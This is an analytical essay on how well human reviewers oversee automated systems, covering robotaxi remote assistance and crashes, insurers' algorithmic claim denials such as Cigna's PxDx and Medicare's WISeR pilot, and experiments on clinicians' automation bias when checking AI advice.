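Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars. In February, when the fleet was about 3,000, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars,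 according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026).

### Who answers, and who can drive

That month Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Nearly all replied that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

Waymo described its process in its letter to Markey. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, which software routes to an available agent certified for that kind of request. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds and then takes a question from another car. The first car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before the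 agent answers. Agents do not watch the cars between questions, and the cars avoid collisions without them.

This is escalation, and it spares the staff the long, uneventful watch that wore down Uber's operators. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. The company opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. In March, Tesla told Markey that remote staff may drive a car directly as a last resort. The companies' letters describe these arrangements:

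| Company | What remote staff normally do | Can they move the car themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training as of February 2026 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards | Yes, at up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths, seeing and hearing what the car does | No |
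| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the car proposes | No |

Senator Edward J. Markey was most critical of Waymo, because about half its agents work in the Philippines and need only a driving licence from there. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, also objects to the longer connection delay, which is 250 milliseconds each way against 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters much less for a question that takes several seconds to read and answer than it would for steering. The objection about licences is stronger, since an agent who has never driven in Texas may not know its traffic rules, though Waymo does train overseas agents in local rules.

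All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much time its agents spend helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars completed about 400,000 paid trips in a week. Even if the agents did nothing but answer questions, they could have spent no more than 1 minute 46 seconds on the average trip. The cars covered about ten miles per trip, including the miles they drove empty, so the agents cannot have been driving them most of the way. The limit does not show how many trips would have gone wrong without an answer.

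### Cruise's crash in San Francisco (2023)

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi with no passengers was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She passed in front of the taxi, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her in front of the taxi and drove away.

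*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them crossed, but it did not treat a collision as likely. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It would have missed her if it had braked at once, but it hit her at 18.6 mph and ran her over.

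The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off one-twentieth of a second later with the woman still underneath. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after such a crash. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because her body was making a wheel slip and the software registered a fault. Without that fault, it could have gone on for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

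Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They had about four seconds to make sense of slightly delayed video and stop the car, if they could stop it at all, so it is hard to blame them for the dragging. The car should have waited for them, as Koopman argues. He suspects that Cruise designed it to clear the road quickly because the city had often complained about stalled taxis blocking traffic.

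The staff's next actions are harder to defend. According to notes a Cruise employee took later, one agent had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Yet it was a bystander who called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. The agents reported the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise did not upgrade it to a major one for two hours. The investigators never interviewed the two agents, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen.

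Koopman also argues that Cruise removed the human from the driver's seat too early, and the evidence strongly supports him on this point. The engineers Cruise hired conceded that an attentive driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

In a later crash investigated by the NTSB, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a student, who had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed it to the curb. This was a much better response than in the earlier crash, but Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. The safety of that design depends on whether the car can detect a person underneath it.

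### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how they handled this information, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. Executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that omitted the dragging, and kept showing it after they had the full video.

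In meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". The internet connection was poor, so the regulators probably could not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The Department of Motor Vehicles heard about the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

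Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, severely criticised Cruise's leaders but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm did not interview the regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion about intent.

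Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years, and a separate $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise another $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days in which the company withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent investigation, and that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million.

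The government penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permit cost Cruise far more. The company halted its driverless cars nationwide, recalled 950 of them to change how they respond to a collision, and cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut (2025)

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, and Waymo cars stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

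The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

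Suppose that *N* cars each ask a question every *T* seconds and that each question takes an agent *s* seconds. The average number of agents busy at any moment is

*Ns*/*T*.

If 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, answering them takes about 4 agents. If every car requests help once every five minutes, it takes 100. At that rate, a company with only 4 agents on duty could answer 8 requests a minute, while its cars would initially send 200. Nearly every car would soon be waiting, and if cars could not move without an answer, each would wait about two hours.

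Waymo's cars did better than that because they can resolve most questions themselves. But if their questions also take 30 seconds, the 70 agents Waymo had in February could keep up with 3,000 cars only if each car asked less than once every 21 minutes on average.

One remote agent can serve many cars because the cars normally need help at different times. In a power cut they all need it at once, and the same could happen in a flood or an earthquake. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Agents who handle each car separately would find it hard to work out the order.

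Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, concluded that regulators should control how taxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has since called for federal oversight too. A useful rule could require a company to show that its cars can clear the road when most of them need help at once.

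Waymo's main remedy after the power cut was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to remote staff. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It began sending the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue of requests but also removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars were usually right without the check, as the 7,000 crossings suggest they were.

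### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Texas officials then counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in that state since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

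The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

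In this case the software had stopped correctly, and the remote agent made it break the law. Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake, and the NTSB has not yet said what caused it.

The incident also shows a limit to the industry's assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but when it requests help because it cannot identify an object confidently, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could have the car stay put whenever it detects a stop arm, whatever the agent says, though a car would then occasionally get stuck behind a parked bus.

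A Waymo car passed another stopped bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman had already pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. Human drivers also passed stopped buses. On 12 January, five of them passed the same bus as a Waymo car, four before it and one after.

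### Waymo's crash record

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company's researchers had published a more detailed comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

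This is much better evidence than Tesla's figures for supervised driving. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, which removes much of the distortion from different roads. The cars had no driver to take over, so the low rate is due to the software and its remote staff. Waymo also lets the public read the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can check its count.

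The human baseline includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it does not prove that a car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. This is the main objection to the baseline, but the gap is too large for it to explain most of the difference. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half of the serious crashes. Everyone else would then have serious crashes at 56% of the average rate, and Waymo's rate, at 10% of the average, would still be 82% lower than theirs. Newer cars with better brakes also account for some of the difference, though hardly for a tenfold one.

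Minor crashes are harder to compare, because human drivers often don't report them, while taxi companies must. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over some 3.2 trillion miles, which is one death per 80 million miles. Average drivers would therefore cause one or two deaths in 127 million miles, so a difference from that could easily be luck. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

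Koopman also criticised the engineering report on Cruise's crash for repeatedly changing its baseline. The report credited the taxi with a machine's precision when the taxi accelerated towards a pedestrian, but compared it with a human driver when it braked late. A company that promises better-than-human reactions should not use human reactions as its standard after a crash.

### Would a human in the seat make it safer?

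Waymo's record is strong evidence that a car can be safe without a human driver. It is weaker evidence about the need for a human supervisor, because it compares the software with human drivers rather than with people supervising software. To measure what a supervisor adds, Waymo would have to run the same software on the same roads with and without one.

The benefit of a supervisor would probably be small. Take a distance over which human drivers would have 100 serious crashes and Waymo's cars have 10. If a supervisor prevented three of those 10 but caused three others through mistaken braking or steering, there would be no net gain. Supervisors would also find it even harder to stay alert than Uber's operators did, because so little would go wrong.

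Driverless taxis can also fail without a serious crash. A person in the driver's seat could have moved a stalled taxi out of a San Francisco junction in seconds, without waiting for an agent.

A supervisor is also more useful when the software is new. Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but that was far too few to show how they would behave after a rare and complicated crash. Anyone sitting in the car that night would have known that it had hit somebody.

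## Insurers' algorithms and the doctors who sign the denials

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. It may decide after the treatment or before it, when the doctor's office asks for permission, which is called prior authorization. In 2025 insurers refused between 12% and 18% of standard prior authorization requests in private Medicare plans, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans, according to an analysis by the research organisation KFF, reported by 710 WOR in *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026).

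Traditionally, a nurse screens a claim, and a doctor who works for the insurer, called a medical director, decides whether to reject it. Software can do much of this work by comparing the codes for the patient's diagnosis and treatment with the insurer's rules, and it can pay routine claims at once. But many states require a medical director to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This review is meant to prevent unfair denials, since the codes leave out most of what the patient's own doctor knows.

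An insurer usually saves money when its doctor approves a denial with a careless click, because it pays for less of the doctor's time and leaves the patient to pay the claim. At Citigroup, by contrast, a trader's careless click cost the bank itself $48 million.

### Cigna's PxDx

In the autumn of 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. In a letter signed by a medical director, the company said the test was not "medically necessary".

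In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to explain how Cigna denied some claims. More than a decade earlier, Cigna had drawn up a list, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses. When a claim's treatment did not match its diagnosis, an algorithm marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. The directors signed these denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

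Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, so it had the figures to see that nobody could be reading the files.

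In terms of the residual-error formula, the doctors reviewed every denial (*r* = 1) but had almost no chance of detecting a wrong one. Even a fully alert reviewer could not have judged whether van Terheyden needed the test without knowing why his doctor had ordered it, so fatigue was at most a minor factor.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. The company called it "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

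The criticism of Cigna concerns the claims that did not match its list. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. Cigna may well have used the list to pay matching claims quickly, but that does not answer the criticism. Van Terheyden had already had his test, as Cigna says, but he still faced a $350 bill, and a patient who has received such a bill may hesitate before agreeing to the next test.

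The system made financial sense only because the review was so quick. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It did so after estimating that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a proper review had cost $200, Cigna would have lost about $65 on every denial.

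Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Reviewing each one by hand would have required many more doctors, and he argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He has a point, since spending $200 to check a $350 bill is also wasteful. But his argument supports letting software decide small claims openly, not having a doctor sign a decision that no doctor has considered.

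Cigna's doctors could have checked the list by drawing 300 denials at random and reading the files properly. They could then have estimated the share of wrong denials to within about six percentage points. At five minutes a file, the review would have taken 25 hours, a quarter of the time they spent signing denials. Cigna could have corrected any errors they found in the list for every later patient.

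### What a signature rule would have changed

Doctors at Cigna already signed the denials, so a law requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing there. A former executive said that some managers had worried about a "legal gray zone" but that the company's lawyers approved the plan.

State officials were more doubtful. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply. In California, insurers must conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds met that standard.

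California has since passed a more specific law, SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use AI and other software to help review whether care is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment.

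PxDx, as ProPublica described it, would break that law, because the doctors did not consider the patient's history. But the law is hard to enforce, because a denial letter looks the same whether the doctor spent a second or an hour on it. The public learned of the 1.2 seconds only because journalists obtained internal spreadsheets. Regulators could require insurers to report how long doctors spend on each denial. An insurer could evade that rule by having doctors leave files open unread, but it could hardly hide one doctor's 121,000 denials in two months. State insurance law also generally does not govern private Medicare plans or the many employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds.

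If California had enforced such a law against PxDx, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying most of these small claims, because a real review costs more than it saves. Patients like van Terheyden would have benefited, but Cigna's customers would have paid for some unnecessary tests through their premiums.

### Why appeals catch so few errors

A patient can appeal against a denial, which gives the insurer another chance to notice a mistake. When van Terheyden appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient needs a test to document one. He then went to an outside reviewer, who found in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

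Few people persist that long over a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, said it made financial sense for an insurer to deny everything and see which claims came back.

Appeals are a biased sample of denials. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures showing that about 80% of appeals against refusals of prior authorization succeeded. She suggested that if PxDx denials were overturned at a similar rate, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. Her worry is reasonable, but the figure does not show that 80% of all denials were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when the mistake is obvious, the bill is large or they know how the system works,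 as van Terheyden did.

Suppose that a share *p* of patients appeal, that a share *q* of the appeals succeed, and that every appeal reaches the right answer. The share of all denials that are wrong must then lie between

*pq* and *pq* + (1 − *p*).

If patients appeal 5% of denials and 80% of those appeals succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 4% to 99%, even if every appeal was decided correctly, because the outcomes of appeals don't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. An audit of 300 randomly chosen files would be far more informative.

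### nH Predict

The same problem affects a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient's care will last by comparing the patient with earlier ones. Many people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, get it through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth used nH Predict for patients in its Medicare Advantage plans who needed care after leaving hospital, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home.

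Such an estimate can help a family plan, but it is a poor rule for when to stop paying. Suppose it correctly gives the median stay for a certain kind of patient as 17 days. Half of these patients will need longer, so an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut them off too early.

In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth. They allege that the company let the program override doctors' judgement, and that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to its estimate and disciplined those who did not. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal a denial and that more than 90% of appeals succeed. Even if both figures are right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%, by the formula above.

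UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the program as a guide that helps it tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need, and says decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That could be accurate as a statement of policy but still misleading about how decisions are made, because an employee who risks discipline for departing from the program's estimate supervises it in name only. The best evidence would be how often staff approved longer stays than the program predicted, and what happened to those employees afterward.

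The plaintiffs may obtain some of that evidence. A judge let part of the case go ahead in February 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

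By August UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. No court had yet ruled on whether nH Predict led to wrongful denials.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

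Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required permission before treatment. That changed in six states on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private technology companies now use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

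CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets software approve a request by itself but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. This is a better check than an appeal against PxDx, because the doctor hasn't yet provided the treatment and has a financial reason to pursue the request.

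The weakness is how CMS pays the companies. For each refusal that stands, a company receives roughly

*sC*(1 − *b*),

where *s* is its share of the savings, *C* is the average amount Medicare recently paid for such a claim in the region, and *b* is the proportion of such claims that Medicare already refused before the pilot. With a made-up share of 10%, an average claim of $1,000 and *b* = 3%, the company earns $97. It earns nothing for an approval. The clinician's time comes out of the $97, so a quicker review is more profitable.

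CMS takes back its payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds, and it cuts payments to companies with poor scores for accuracy and timeliness. But the cut is only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS (EFF, 2026). A company paid for 1,000 refusals could more than make up for the full 10% cut by adding 112 more, as long as those weren't overturned either. CMS can also withhold payments and demand corrective action, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

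In the first three months, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them, and one, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. CMS chose these treatments because they were overused, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. However, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

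Many of the early failures were administrative. Genzeon, which handles New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters by late February. Both blamed start-up problems that they said they had largely fixed, and Zyter said its clinical reviews were unaffected. Innovaccer, in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

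These delays affected patients whether or not clinicians eventually approved the treatment. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned on arrival that he needed approval. In a survey, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

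The pilot reduced treatment. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) adds that use of treatments CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly. The pilot therefore probably caused the drop. The records also included patients who were not on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

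The study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring permission at all. It also doesn't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, which Hannah Neprash, its lead author, called the key question. The drop in treatments shrank after the first three months, perhaps because doctors learned how to get requests approved or because patients whose treatment had been delayed then received it. CMS has some grounds for optimism. When it introduced prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. But those measures would not capture the pain of a patient who waited two months for an injection.

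In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

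## Experiments on clinicians who check AI advice

Cigna's doctors had almost no chance of catching a wrong denial, because they signed without opening the patient's file. The clinicians in the experiments below looked at each case and had no financial reason to agree with the software. Researchers gave them advice that was sometimes wrong and counted the errors they missed. In ordinary practice nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong, so such experiments are the best way to estimate a reviewer's detection rate, the *d* in the residual-error formula.

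### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

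| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggested ratings that were too high, which can lead to tests the patient doesn't need.

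All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment does not show how they would have done unaided. A wrong rating also doesn't always affect the patient, since "negative" and "benign" both lead to routine screening. And an error rate of 30% is high for a product that a hospital would buy. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases, the table implies that an inexperienced reader will be right in

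79.7%(1 − *e*) + 19.8%*e*

of them. That is about 62% at the planted error rate, but 77% if the system errs only 5% of the time. Suppose an inexperienced reader would score 70% unaided. The system would then help as long as it was wrong less than about 16% of the time. The sum assumes that rare errors mislead people no more than common ones do, which is optimistic given the vigilance experiments.

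A later study tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at these cases less. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias as a matter of attention, because many readers seem to have gathered less evidence, rather than weighed the evidence and then deferred to the AI.

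### Flawed advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

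Doctors offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error of about six points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The loss was presumably larger among doctors who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

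Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct AI advice greatly improved decisions in the simulation, but incorrect advice pushed accuracy below its baseline.

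Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors without planting any errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The researchers had picked difficult cases, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

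Over-reliance does not explain all 29. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other 120 consultations, where the doctors could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of these, and in 19 of those (40%) the doctor made the same mistake. Hard cases mislead both doctors and software, so only the difference of about 17 percentage points could come from seeing the suggestion. With so few cases, even that difference could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more.

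Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. The comparison favoured the assistant because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool. The gains were largest in the hardest cases, and the assistant lowered accuracy by about 8 points in the easiest quarter, but I would not read much into that pattern.

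The researchers judged a case's difficulty by how the unaided doctors had done on it. A case on which those doctors did badly by chance would therefore count as hard, and the assistant would seem to have improved doctors' performance on it.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The paper presents this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but that overstates the result. If the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, copying it would barely change their notes, and the comparison does not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was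 wrong.

### Drafts of messages to patients

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor edits and sends. Biro and colleagues tested this form of prior approval in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 messages, and four of the AI's drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. At that rate, about 15% of messages would have gone out with an error, compared with 22% without review.

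Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, so their opinion was a poor guide to how well they had checked them. Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and doctors may read more or less carefully when a real patient is waiting.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York for about ten months and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. A clinician who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, but the figure does not measure how carefully clinicians checked the drafts they used.

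Carefully checking an AI draft may also take a doctor longer than writing the reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that conclusion from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. If that is right, a draft saves time mainly when the doctor doesn't check it properly.

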